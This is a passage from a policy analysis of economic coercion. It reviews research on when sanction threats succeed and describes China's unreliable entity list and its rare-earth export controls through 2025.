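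The first column also overstates the success of threats, because a threat that fails and is then carried out moves to the second column. Counting all 625 threats lowers their success rate to 21 percent, below the 33 percent for imposed sanctions. The ranking depends on which threats are counted, and neither ranking measures cause and effect. Senders choose whom to threaten and when to follow through, and the targets with the most to lose may leave the sample early. A fair test would randomly assign similar targets to be threatened or sanctioned. Even that test would miss part of the value of imposing sanctions, since targets would soon ignore a government known never to carry out its threats.

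### What successful threats have in common

Dozens of studies have tried to explain why some sanctions work, and they often contradict each other. They may disagree, for example, on whether pressure on allies succeeds more or less often. A finding can appear or vanish depending on which other factors the statistical model includes. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* by estimating models for all 262,143 combinations of 18 factors from the literature, using the 1971–2000 data and the relaxed definition of success.

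A major or severe expected cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution were both linked to success at both stages, almost regardless of what else was in the model. The political importance of the issue was robustly linked to success only at the threat stage. Bapat and colleagues report that their main findings also hold under the strict definition.

Other effects were consistent in direction but statistically significant in only about half of the models. Threats were more successful when the sender also offered inducements or was the United States. They were less successful against democracies, when several issues were at stake, and when the threatened measure was financial or a restriction on exports. Rivalry between the two governments had no consistent effect, so the results do not support Drezner's argument that rivals concede less. This may be because senders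 avoid making hopeless threats against rivals, but the regressions cannot establish whether that is the reason.

In the models of Bapat and colleagues, the involvement of an international institution had a consistent effect on success, but the number of senders did not. The institutional effect is easy to confuse with an advantage for large coalitions, because 51 percent of multilateral efforts with a known outcome in the full data set succeeded under the strict definition, against 31 percent of unilateral ones. *Coercive Trade Policy*, by Anesi and Facchini, offers a possible reason why institutions matter. In its model, a government acting alone demands so much that the other side refuses and a trade war follows. Governments that commit themselves to an international body can do better, even if nobody can directly enforce its rulings.

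A sanction threat might work because the target fears the damage, or because making the threat reveals that the sender is serious. Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013), in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, tested these explanations against each other with a statistical model that includes the sequence of choices each government faces. They found robust support for the explanation based on fear of damage, which they tied to the target's dependence on the sender, and no evidence that threats work by revealing the sender's seriousness.

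This fits Bapat and colleagues' finding on expected costs better than it fits their finding on trade dependence. They measured dependence as bilateral trade divided by the target's national income, and found no clear link with the success of threats. Trade volume is a poor guide for technology controls anyway, since trade in rare-earth magnets, for example, is small but critical.

Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, added a third explanation, public commitment, and tested all three on 556 cases with a recorded public threat. They measured expected cost using the coders' grades of minor, major and severe. Among cases that ended at the threat stage, each step up that scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. A one-grade increase would thus raise a threat's chance of success from 25 percent to 66 percent.

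That figure is probably too high, because the sample leaves out failed threats that led to sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi found that senders were more likely to follow through when they expected the target to suffer badly. The sample is therefore most likely to omit failed threats of costly sanctions, which makes such threats look more successful than they were.

Walentek and colleagues measured uncertainty by the number of alliance links separating the two governments, and public commitment by how democratic the sender was, on the theory that democratic leaders face higher audience costs. Neither measure predicted whether a threat would succeed. Threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the sender was a democracy or a close diplomatic partner of the target, but that comparison is also subject to the selection problem. It therefore gives little reason to think that a threat from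 Washington is more believable than one from Beijing simply because American leaders face voters.

The severity of the cost is therefore the best-supported of these explanations, but the support is less independent than it looks because Bapat, Walentek and their colleagues used versions of the same data. Coders judged expected costs from news reports and sometimes from history books, and a coder who knows that a target gave in may rate the threat as more costly than it seemed at the time.

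### Testing the bargaining model

Morgan and Kobayashi tested whether governments behave as the threat game predicts. According to the model, threats should work better when carrying them out would cost the sender little and when the issue matters a lot to the sender. They found some support for the first prediction, but the effect lost statistical significance once they controlled for trade, alliances, type of government and the clarity of the demand. Contrary to the second prediction, threats over security issues succeeded less often.

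Their simplest model implies a success rate of about 23 percent for a threat that would cost the sender little and does not concern security. The rate falls to about 11 percent for a threat that concerns security, and to 8 percent for one that does not but would be costly to the sender. The security result held when they added controls, but it weakened or disappeared when they accounted for how senders choose whom to threaten.

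Morgan and Kobayashi's finding also contradicts that of Bapat and colleagues, who found that threats are more likely to succeed when the issue is important. The two teams defined importance differently. Bapat and colleagues included human rights and attempts to destabilise a government, while Morgan and Kobayashi counted only military action, territorial disputes and the supply of weapons or materials to third parties. The narrower definition is closer to the disputes behind chip controls, so it is the better guide here, but the finding deserves only modest confidence because the effect reverses when the definition changes.

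The model was also wrong about senders. It predicts that they will follow through on threats less often when sanctions would hurt the target badly, but in the data they did so more often.

Clear demands, which the model does not cover, had a strong effect on whether threats succeeded. The estimate implies that a threat with a 10 percent chance of success would have about a 32 percent chance if the sender spelled out what the target had to change. This agrees with Schelling's point that the victim must know what the sender wants, and it is the most direct statistical evidence against relying on vague warnings to win concessions. But senders may state their demands most clearly when they ask for something modest.

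Morgan and Kobayashi explain the model's failure by looking first at how companies respond to sanctions. A government imposes sanctions by passing a law requiring its own firms to stop trading, and they may comply, evade the law or break it. Meanwhile, their foreign customers look for other suppliers. If sanctions block $3 million of trade a year, the target pays the cost of adjusting, perhaps only once, rather than losing $3 million every year until they end. If enforcement is lax, it may pay almost nothing. Once firms have adjusted, the two governments have little left to bargain over.

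The account is plausible, but Morgan and Kobayashi proposed it to explain disappointing results and did not test it. It would also apply differently to a chokepoint, because a factory that cannot find another supplier cannot adjust in a few months, so the pressure to concede lasts longer.

### The price of an empty threat

If a government threatens sanctions and then backs down, other governments may take its next threat less seriously. Scholars often assumed this without testing it, until Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) examined how targets responded to the United States' record on earlier threats. Peterson argued that a threatened government considers what happened to others that resisted, and that resisting looks safer if Washington backed down against them. *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, a summary of the study, reports that, as he expected, targets were less likely to give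 in when the United States had not carried out earlier threats.

For technology controls, this means that announcing a chip rule and not enforcing it might weaken a government's later threats, even against countries that had no part in the original dispute. But withdrawing a control is not always backing down. The TIES dataset codes capitulation by the sender separately from a negotiated settlement, and a government that suspends a rule in return for mineral shipments has gained a concession. Other governments might even conclude that its threats are worth taking seriously. They might also conclude that its security rules can be bargained away, which would make resistance and counter-threats more attractive.

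### How much applies to chips and rare earths

The data on sanction threats are old. *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)* is still the latest release on the TIES project's page. The project team had hoped to reach 2010 but stopped at 2005 because information on recent cases was incomplete and many disputes were unresolved. The encyclopedia entry *Sanction threats* (Morgan, 2025) still relies on this data set to conclude that sanctions look much more useful once threats are counted.

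Coercion between great powers makes up a small part of the record. The United States was the main sender in 48 percent of the 1,412 cases. China was not among the five most frequent senders, so it accounts for at most 34 cases, all before it had a comprehensive export control law. It was the target in about 45. In one campaign, the United States threatened governments that had joined the International Criminal Court and would not exempt Americans from prosecution. Because each target counts as a separate case, that campaign makes up 71 cases, or 5 percent of the data.

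Trade disputes make up 48 percent of the cases, and a demand to lower a tariff is easier to grant than a demand to give up a military programme. The overall success rates are therefore a poor predictor of success in disputes over chips. Including trade disputes matters less for the test of the bargaining model, since Morgan and Kobayashi got similar results when they excluded them.

More seriously, the data set includes only restrictions that come with a demand. A chip control meant only to preserve a lead would not qualify, however much damage it did. The coding manual lists "deny strategic materials" among the possible issues in a dispute, so the data set may include related cases, but only those in which the sender asked the target to change something.

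The data also leave out most standing threats. American law, for example, threatens sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism, but the coders opened a case only when a government broke the rule. This was reasonable, because counting every law-abiding country as a success would have greatly exaggerated how well threats work. But nobody can use these data to learn whether a blacklist deters anyone before it has names on it. All the targets in the data are states, whereas Clayton and colleagues note that the United States and China threaten foreign firms as well as governments.

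The coders could also record only that the target gave in, the sender gave up, the two settled or they reached a stalemate. A country that endured a control while building its own chip industry would count as a stalemate, and so would one that endured it without building anything. If the country retaliated with a control and a demand of its own, that would count as a separate case. The data therefore show how often threats win concessions, but not how often they speed up a rival's programmes or start a round of retaliation.

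The robust finding about severe costs applies better to technology controls between the United States and China than the one about international institutions. It gives each government a reason to threaten to restrict the inputs the other can least easily replace, although it doesn't show how long those inputs will stay hard to replace. International institutions are unlikely to help either government against the other. Both hold vetoes in the UN Security Council, so neither can obtain the Council's backing for controls on its rival.

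The result most relevant to technology controls concerns export restrictions. Bapat and colleagues found that threats to restrict exports succeeded less often than other threats, though the difference was significant in only about half of their models. They found no clear pattern once sanctions were imposed. The export category covers goods of every kind, so a threat to withhold grain counts the same as a threat to withhold machine tools.

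The poor result may be due to what sanctions cost the sender. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, argues that targets believe threats to cut aid because doing so costs the sender little and can hurt the target badly. An export ban usually costs the sender's own companies their sales, and the target may be able to buy elsewhere. A ban on rare-earth magnets is closer to an aid cut, because the sender loses little revenue and the target can be badly hurt. A ban on advanced chips puts far more revenue at risk for the American companies that sell them.

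## China's unreliable entity list: a broad warning kept in reserve

The statistics on sanction threats leave out blacklists with no names on them, such as China's "unreliable entity list" in its early years. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced this list for foreign companies in May 2019, two weeks after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. MOFCOM added no names until February 2023. It has since listed dozens of companies and other organisations, nearly all of them in 2025, so the list can be studied first as an open-ended warning and then in use.

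### From quiet pressure to written rules

China punished foreign countries and companies long before it had an unreliable entity list, but it seldom admitted it. *China's New Sanctions Policy* (Xing, 2025) gives two examples. During a dispute over a South China Sea shoal in 2012, China cut banana imports from the Philippines by tightening quarantine inspections. In 2017, after South Korea accepted an American missile defence system, China held up approvals for Korean pop culture while state media encouraged boycotts of Korean goods. Because officials denied any link to the disputes, the other governments found it hard to bring a case under trade rules, and China could relax the measures without appearing to back down.

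Medeiros and Polk (2025), in *China's New Economic Weapons*, trace China's turn to written law to four events. The first was the Huawei listing. Chinese officials had no legal means of hitting American companies in the same way, and answering tariffs with tariffs put China at a disadvantage because it sold far more to the United States than it bought. The second was a series of American and European measures over Hong Kong and Xinjiang in 2020 and 2021. China responded by sanctioning at least 61 people and ten organisations in the first half of 2021, then passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, mainly to give those sanctions a legal basis. The third was the Western sanctions on Russia in 2022, and the fourth was the American chip controls of October 2022.

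In answers to the press, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2020) denied that the list was a response to American action against Huawei, WeChat and TikTok, and called the new rules a normal step in planned legislative work. But it said that work began in May 2019, the month the United States listed Huawei. The American law firm WilmerHale, in *China's Unreliable Entities List* (2020), called the list a countermeasure, and the timing supports that view.

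Some Chinese scholars had wanted a legal system of this kind. Machida's *Economic Coercion or Economic Sanction* cites a 2020 paper by Fang, who counted 17 Chinese economic sanctions since the 1940s, 12 of them after 2010, and urged the government to put its practice into domestic law. Writing sanctions into law was awkward for a government that had always opposed sanctions without United Nations backing, which may be why the new laws are worded as countermeasures and as a defense of China's rights.

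Xing counted 46 formal sanctions between 2019 and 2024, each of which a Chinese agency announced, described as a punishment and tied to a specific dispute. The annual number rose from one in 2019 to 15 in 2024, and about 72 percent of the 46 had American targets. Most were narrow, with entry bans, business restrictions and asset freezes on particular people and firms. Xing argues that China chose narrow sanctions to show resolve in public without the trade disruption and capital flight that broad ones could bring.

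### What the 2020 rules allow

MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) took effect on 19 September 2020, the day the ministry issued them. They have 14 short articles and apply to any foreign company, organisation or individual.

The provisions give two grounds for a listing. The first is endangering China's "national sovereignty, security or development interests". The second is cutting off normal dealings with a Chinese company, or discriminating against it, in a way that violates "normal market transaction principles" and causes serious damage. The provisions do not define these phrases. An American supplier that stops selling to Huawei because US law forbids the sale could easily fall under the second ground. In *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List*, a note for the Chinese law firm JunHe, Tang (2020) warned of this dilemma for companies that must also obey foreign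 sanctions and export controls.

A committee drawn from several government departments runs the list, and its office is in the commerce ministry. The committee must announce any investigation it opens, and the company may defend itself. It weighs the harm to China, the harm to Chinese companies, whether the conduct followed international trade rules, and any "other factors". Under Article 8, however, it can skip the investigation when it considers the facts clear.

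It can then choose one or more penalties:

- a restriction or ban on trade with China
- a restriction or ban on investment in China
- entry bans, and the loss of work or residence permits, for the company's staff
- a fine, for which the provisions set no maximum
- "other necessary measures"

A Chinese company that needs to keep trading with a listed firm can apply for permission.

The committee may also give the company a deadline to correct its behaviour, and no penalty applies until the deadline passes. If the company does so in time and undoes the consequences, the committee must take it off the list. Otherwise the company can apply for removal and the committee decides as it sees fit. The provisions mention no appeal to a court.

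The deadline comes close to an assurance in Schelling's sense, but the committee does not have to set a deadline. Medeiros and Polk review the first 38 listings and mention no case in which it did.

### Almost four years without a name

The American delivery company FedEx looked likely to be the first entry. Within 24 hours of the May 2019 announcement, state media reported an investigation into FedEx for diverting Huawei packages to the United States that had been sent from Japan to China. When the rules came out in 2020, the state-backed *Global Times* again named FedEx as a probable target, along with the British bank HSBC. China listed neither company. Medeiros and Polk suggest that the list was not yet workable when the FedEx case arose. That is a fair explanation for 2019, but it doesn't explain why the first listing came 29 months after China published the rules.

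China may not have needed to list anyone, since Clayton and colleagues' comparison suggests that vague threats work best on companies. Chinese officials may also have been more specific in private. The encyclopedia article *Unreliable Entity List* cites a *New York Times* report that officials told foreign companies at a meeting that they could be listed for moving production out of China beyond normal diversification, or for helping to carry out American sanctions. If this second-hand account is right, some companies received a much clearer demand than the published rules contain.

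Or companies may have decided that the list was mostly noise. The South China Morning Post's *China's Unreliable Entity List sounds dire* (2020) predicted within days of the rules that they would not "bite foreign firms any time soon". It noted that the rules were about 1,500 Chinese characters long and the ministry's reassuring explanation was twice that length. The ministry said it had no preset list of companies and no timetable, and that law-abiding firms need not worry. In the newspaper's view, China was courting foreign business to keep its economy from separating from America's. If so, officials had to reassure investors they wanted to keep, and in doing so they also reassured the companies they might have wanted to frighten.

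*Performing Panda* (Onstad, 2024), by a US Air Force officer, contains the most detailed record of Chinese signals to the United States in this period. It compiles 52 events from press reports, government statements and social media, covering November 2012 to October 2022, the first two terms of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They include occasions when American actions angered China but China only complained.

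Onstad classified the coercive events by whether the government announced the measure openly or used one it could disown, such as a boycott, and by how likely the target was to hold out. Onstad rated ordinary companies least likely to hold out, defence contractors and campaign groups more likely, and the US government most likely.

Onstad found only four cases of economic coercion against American targets in Xi's first term, none of them a formal sanction. In the second term there were 12 formal sanctions, six boycotts that the authorities encouraged, six cases of selective regulation and five rebukes in the official press. China had begun to target American officials as well as companies. Onstad argues that Xi wanted China to look powerful at home and abroad, but that dependence on American trade kept the measures mild and "largely performative". China sanctioned 28 members of the first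 Trump administration on their last day in office. After Washington sanctioned 11 Hong Kong officials, China sanctioned 11 Americans. It never put FedEx on the unreliable entity list, and it did not act on a state newspaper's May 2019 threat to restrict rare-earth exports.

That last threat had some effect anyway. A bill to secure American rare-earth supplies appeared in the House of Representatives the next month, and parts of it went into the annual defence law. Congress had been considering such bills since 2010, so the threat probably helped an existing effort.

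Onstad linked Chinese actions to their causes mainly by timing and did not measure whether each action worked. Onstad also concedes that retaliation carried over from the tariff war could explain the trend just as well as concern for reputation. The word "performative" also fits poorly after April 2025, when China restricted rare earths. A manufacturer that had ignored such warnings because of the earlier record would have been caught without stock.

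The study contains evidence that companies gave in to Chinese pressure, though not because of the list. Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters were using to track the police. Amazon withdrew products that had drawn criticism, and Gap withdrew a T-shirt with a map of China that left out Taiwan, though it did not sell the shirt in China. Publicised boycotts later became rarer, which Onstad thinks may mean that companies had started to censor themselves. In these cases each company knew what had caused offence and could easily fix it, which fits Morgan and Kobayashi's finding that clear demands succeed more often. By contrast, a company worried about the list might have had to break American law by continuing to supply a Chinese customer.

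Surveys by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, do not separate the effects of the unreliable entity list from those of other problems. In the council's *2019 Member Survey* (2019), 81 percent of companies said trade tensions had affected their Chinese business, up from 73 percent a year earlier. Nearly half reported lost sales, mostly because of tariffs. Export Compliance Daily's *USCBC Members More Concerned About Chinese Tech Self-Sufficiency Push* (2021) reported that the proportion affected was about the same two years later, and that about a quarter of companies were moving more production, data or services into China to keep their access to the market. Cautious companies would be expected to do this, but tariffs or Chinese data rules could also have led them to do it.

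More recent surveys show that these companies have many other worries. In the US-China Business Council's *Member Survey* (2026), 86 percent of 171 companies said that US-China relations had affected them, and many reported Chinese customers switching to suppliers from other countries. The council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which surveyed only 21 companies, found that slow American licensing had made them look like unreliable suppliers. This suggests that Chinese customers can reach that view without an official list. Just over a quarter of the companies also reported Chinese retaliation in their sector, including over rare-earth approvals.

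The most likely effect of the empty list was to make companies somewhat more cautious where they had a free choice, such as what to say about Taiwan or where to build their next factory. There is no sign that it led any company to break American law for a Chinese customer. It did not restrain the US government either, which imposed its broadest chip controls two years after the rules came out.

### The first listings

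On 16 February 2023 China finally listed two companies, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense, for selling arms to Taiwan. It barred them from trade with China and from new investment there, banned their executives from entering the country, and set fines at twice the value of their arms contracts with Taiwan since the list took effect, without giving a figure. The United States has long prohibited arms sales to China, so neither company had business there to lose.

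In May 2024 the ministry listed three more arms makers, which were units of Boeing, General Atomics and General Dynamics. The listings came around the inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing distrusts. At the same time, the ministry publicly warned Caplugs, an American component maker with factories in Shanghai and Hangzhou, for passing goods bought in China to Lockheed and Raytheon. Unlike the two arms makers, Caplugs had business in China to lose. A listing can therefore put pressure on a company's suppliers even when the company itself loses no sales.

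In September 2024 the ministry opened its first formal investigation of a company outside the arms trade, PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. PVH had removed Xinjiang cotton from its supply chain to comply with an American law on forced labour. The ministry asked it to document whether it had discriminated against Xinjiang products in the previous three years.

Three weeks later the ministry published answers to ten common questions about the list. Geopolitechs' *China's MOFCOM*, a translation with commentary, argues that China had until then tolerated companies that cut ties with Chinese suppliers under foreign legal pressure. The answers confirmed that the committee could list a company for cutting ties even when national security was not at stake, and that it could do so without a complaint or an investigation. Companies could try to limit the damage by correcting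 their behaviour within any deadline they were given, applying for removal, or having a Chinese partner ask for permission to keep trading with them.

Most of this repeated the 2020 provisions almost word for word, and the answers still did not explain what normal market principles were. Companies could learn more from the timing of the answers, because the ministry drew attention to the second ground just as it first used it, against a company that could not satisfy both governments.

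### What the listings of 2025 cost

The table combines the first 38 listings, as Medeiros and Polk record them, with those announced later. Of the 72 listings in total, 67 date from 2025. A dash means the relief announcements described below do not cover that group.

| Announced | Listed | Stated reason or apparent trigger | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2 arms makers | Arms sales to Taiwan | – |
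| May 2024 | 3 arms makers | Arms sales to Taiwan | – |
| January 2025 | 21 defence companies, in three batches | Arms sales to Taiwan; followed new US technology controls | – |
| February 2025 | PVH and Illumina | Discrimination against Chinese companies; followed US tariffs | Illumina's equipment ban lifted in November 2025 |
| 4 March 2025 | 10 companies in defence trade with Taiwan | US tariffs | Measures removed in November 2025 |
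| 4 April 2025 | 11 companies, including the drone maker Skydio | US tariffs | Suspended since May 2025 |
| 9 April 2025 | 6 companies | US tariffs | Suspended in May, removed in August 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 3 companies | Military technology cooperation with Taiwan | – |
| 9 October 2025 | 14 organisations, including TechInsights | For some, anti-drone technology supplied to Taiwan | – |

Medeiros and Polk calculate that 95 percent of the first 38 entities listed were American companies involved in defence trade with Taiwan. They describe most uses of the list as symbolic, and Machida reached a similar conclusion after the January 2025 listings. China usually named a particular subsidiary rather than the whole group. Boeing's defence unit, for example, is on the list, but its airliner business in China continues. This keeps a much larger threat in reserve. Onstad points out that if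 China sanctioned all of Boeing, the company might reconsider competing for US government contracts.

The early listings failed to stop arms sales. All ten entities added on 2 January 2025 were divisions or joint ventures of Lockheed, Raytheon and General Dynamics, groups that already had a unit on the list. The companies may not have had much choice, since the US government decides which arms to sell to Taiwan.

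Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had more at stake. It had reportedly lobbied to have Chinese competitors included in a bill that would shut them out of parts of the American market. China listed it in February 2025 and in March barred it from exporting sequencers to China. Medeiros and Polk expected the ban to leave Illumina's operations inside China unaffected, but the ban still stopped sales of imported machines for about eight months. PVH, listed at the same time, also had real business in China, yet the ministry did not immediately announce any penalty. Medeiros and Polk think this was deliberate, because spreading the case over an investigation, a finding, consultations and a listing left officials room to negotiate at every stage.

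Xing argued in The Diplomat in January 2025 that China's sanctions could no longer be called "symbolic", using Skydio, the largest American drone maker, as the main example. After China sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, Chinese firms had to stop supplying it with critical components, and it had to look for replacements. But that sanction was separate from the unreliable entity list, to which China added Skydio almost six months later. The sanction hurt Skydio because the company depended on Chinese parts, and any measure that cut them off would have done the same.

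The autumn listings reached further. In September China added Saronic, Aerkomm and Oceaneering, according to Xinhua's *China adds 3 U.S. firms to unreliable entity list* (2025). The October group included TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that China also prohibited people and organisations within the country from dealing with the 14, and in particular from sending them data. For a company that sells technical information, this could matter more than a ban on trading goods. The October group also included the Halifax International Security Forum, an annual conference in Canada, according to Report's *China commerce ministry adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list*. A trade ban can do little to hurt a conference, so that listing seems meant only to express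 disapproval.

### Getting off the list

The 2020 provisions let a company get off the list by changing its behaviour, but in 2025 companies usually got off through a trade deal between the two governments. In May, China suspended the measures against all 17 companies it had listed in April, initially for 90 days for the first 11, as Xinhua's *China halts unreliable entity list, export control measures on certain US firms* (2025) reports. In August it dropped the measures against the other six and extended the suspension for the 11. After talks in Kuala Lumpur it extended that suspension again, for a year from 10 November, and removed the measures it had announced on 4 March, according to Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025). MLex's *China to adjust Unreliable Entity List measures on US companies* (2025) adds that these included the ban on Illumina's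 equipment. The suspension for the 11 now runs into January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025).

The ministry said it took these steps to carry out what the two governments had agreed, and did not say that any of the companies had stopped doing what it objected to. A company listed in response to a tariff could not have avoided the listing by behaving differently, so the listing gave it no reason to change its behavior, but it did give Washington something to bargain for. The announcements gave no relief to the arms makers listed before March 2025, which suggests that China was more willing to bargain away its responses to tariffs than its protests over Taiwan.

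Suspension does not fully restore trade either. Chinese companies may apply to deal with the 11 firms, and the committee approves the applications it considers eligible. Officials can therefore still refuse a particular sale while the listing is suspended.

China has also penalised some of the same companies in other ways. In June 2026 its finance ministry barred government buyers from buying products from 46 American entities, though not from American-funded businesses operating in China. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), the 46 included several Lockheed affiliates already on the unreliable entity list.

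## China's export control law and the licensing of rare earths

The unreliable entity list has mostly hit arms makers with no Chinese sales to lose. The export control law affects foreign companies that buy from China, and a carmaker that needs Chinese magnets is far more exposed than those arms makers. The law also began as a framework without named targets, but since 2023 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has used it to ban exports of one material after another or require licenses for them.

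### The 2020 law

The law was already planned before the Huawei listing of May 2019, so it did not originate as an answer to it. NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* shows that the bill was a backup item on the legislature's 2018 work plan, although the legislature first debated MOFCOM's draft in December 2019.

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers military and nuclear goods, "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, and anything else the government considers relevant to national security. It applies to technology, services and technical data as well as goods. Its definition of exporting includes cases where a Chinese citizen or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, so sharing controlled technical data in a conversation can be an export.

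Officials publish a list of controlled items, and exporters need a licence for everything on it. Officials can also control an unlisted item temporarily, for up to two years at a time. For any other item, an exporter must still apply for a licence if it knows, or should know, that a sale might endanger China's security or interests. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, officials can ban exports of an item altogether, or only to a particular country or company.

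The buyer must also certify who will use the item and for what, and promise not to change the use or pass the item on without Chinese consent. Officials can blacklist a buyer that breaks these rules or that "may endanger national security or interest". The blacklist is usually called the export control list. A Chinese company that sells controlled goods to a listed buyer without special permission risks a fine of 10 to 20 times the value of the deal. An applicant refused a licence can ask the authorities to reconsider, but their second decision is final.

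The law's reach abroad was unclear at first. Article 44 makes foreign companies liable for breaking Chinese export control rules, but the law did not specify when those rules covered products made in other countries. Article 48 also leaves open how China may respond to another country's abuse of export controls. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of China (2020)* translates the response as "counter measures", while Shine's *New export-control lists to protect national interests*, a Chinese news report from the day the law passed, uses "reciprocal measures". The second phrase suggests a response in kind, but the article does not require one.

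MOFCOM has been able to retaliate without invoking Article 48. Its October 2025 notice on foreign-made goods and its January 2026 notice on Japan both cite national security instead. Citing national security lets the ministry describe a control as a routine precaution even when the timing suggests retaliation.

### The regulations of December 2024

The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), in force since 1 December 2024, replaced four older sets of rules and set out how licensing works under the law. A single licence covers one shipment to one user and lasts up to a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years, but is open only to exporters with an internal compliance system, a record of such exports and fairly stable customers. For simple cases, such as returning a repaired item, the exporter registers the shipment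 and receives a certificate.

MOFCOM has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on a licence, but a company waiting for a sensitive material cannot rely on that deadline. It does not apply to exports with a significant effect on national security, which go to the State Council, or to buyers on a "watch list" of companies that failed to cooperate with checks. Time spent consulting experts or visiting the buyer does not count towards the 45 days.

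The application includes the contract, a technical description and proof of the final user and use, which MOFCOM may ask the buyer's government to certify. After the sale, the exporter reports on shipping, arrival, installation and use. However, Chinese companies may not accept a foreign government's export control inspection without MOFCOM's consent.

Article 49 allows MOFCOM to apply the rules when a foreign company moves certain goods from one foreign country to another. These can be foreign goods containing specified Chinese items, foreign goods made with specified Chinese technology, or specified goods from China itself. The article did not name the items, so it did not apply to any goods during its first ten months.

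### From gallium to rare earths

The 2023 licensing requirements for gallium and germanium applied to every destination. In December 2024, two days after the new regulations took effect, MOFCOM issued Notice 46, which targeted the United States. It banned all dual-use exports to American military users or for military use. Under a second clause, MOFCOM would in principle refuse to license gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamond, for any buyer in the United States, and would examine graphite sales more strictly.

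In February 2025 MOFCOM added items made from five more metals, including tungsten and molybdenum, to the licensing list. On 4 April it added seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule took effect the same day, so buyers had no notice period in which to stockpile. Although it only required licences, it did more damage than the ban on exports to the United States, because it applied to every country and covered magnets that carmakers could not replace. Manufacturers add dysprosium and terbium to neodymium magnets to keep them strongly magnetic at the high temperatures inside a car's drive motor.

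MOFCOM said that electronic components and products made from the magnets needed no licence, according to a summary of the rules by the American law firm Pillsbury. A foreign manufacturer unable to get magnets could therefore sometimes buy the finished Chinese component instead, which would shift more manufacturing to China and leave the buyer no less dependent on it.

MOFCOM also began to apply the rules abroad before it published any rule on foreign-made goods. Geopolitechs, citing South Korean media, reports that MOFCOM wrote to Korean makers of batteries, displays, electric vehicles and other equipment soon after the April controls. In the letters, MOFCOM told the companies to stop exporting anything containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors, and warned of unspecified penalties.

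The controls pushed prices in China and abroad in opposite directions. *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*, by the minerals consultancy Project Blue, describes downward pressure on Chinese prices in the months after April 2025. Chinese producers had material they could not ship, while foreign buyers competed for the supply already outside China. Project Blue expected the October package to repeat the pattern, with a rush of foreign orders before the start date and then a large premium outside China. Such a premium hurts foreign manufacturers but makes mines and separation plants outside China more profitable while it lasts.

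It is harder to measure how strictly MOFCOM has used its powers. The regulations require it to tell each applicant the result, but they do not require it to publish how many applications it receives, approves or refuses. Outsiders have to infer its decisions from customs data, in which a refusal looks the same as a slow approval or a buyer who gave up. The data do show that the steep fall in exports in April and May 2025 was not a lasting embargo. In August 2025, China shipped nearly 256 tons of rare-earth magnets to Japan, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

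### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025, shortly after the US Affiliates Rule, China announced six more export control notices. One added five rare earths, bringing the controlled total to 12 of the 17. Others covered lithium batteries and their materials, superhard materials, and the furnaces, presses and chemicals that rare-earth producers use. Of the last two, Notice 61 covered foreign-made goods and Notice 62 covered technology.

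*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) was the first published use of Article 49. Under its main test, the maker of a listed foreign-made product needs a Chinese licence to send it to any country except China if listed Chinese materials make up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. The listed materials are mostly metals and alloys of the seven rare earths controlled in April. The listed products are samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules containing either kind of magnet, and "targets", the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films.

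A separate rule covers products made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets. In the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the rule applies only if the product also contains Chinese rare earths. Pillsbury and Geopolitechs both describe Chinese technology as enough by itself. Article 49 supports their reading, under which the rule would still cover the products of a producer that has replaced Chinese ore but uses Chinese methods.

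MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, for any use that might improve military capabilities, and for buyers on its export control or watch lists, along with their subsidiaries owned 50 percent or more. It would decide case by case on goods for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. It would do the same for the machines and materials used to produce those chips, and for AI research with potential military uses. Other civilian buyers would go through the ordinary review.

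Geopolitechs points out that these chip thresholds are almost identical to the American ones, and that the ownership rule resembles the Affiliates Rule. Copying American rules works as a signal because American officials know how much trouble such rules cause. The case-by-case category is probably the most useful part for bargaining. Chip factories need small amounts of rare earths, for example to line the chambers where plasma etches the chips, and China could license those amounts generously or hardly at all.

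Notice 62 required licences to export rare-earth technology. China had already banned exports of several rare-earth processing technologies in December 2023 under its foreign trade law, but the new notice covered many more ways of passing on knowledge, including patent licences, joint research, consulting and employment. Chinese citizens would need permission to give substantial help to a foreign rare-earth mine, refinery or magnet plant. Geopolitechs compares this to the US rule that stops Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

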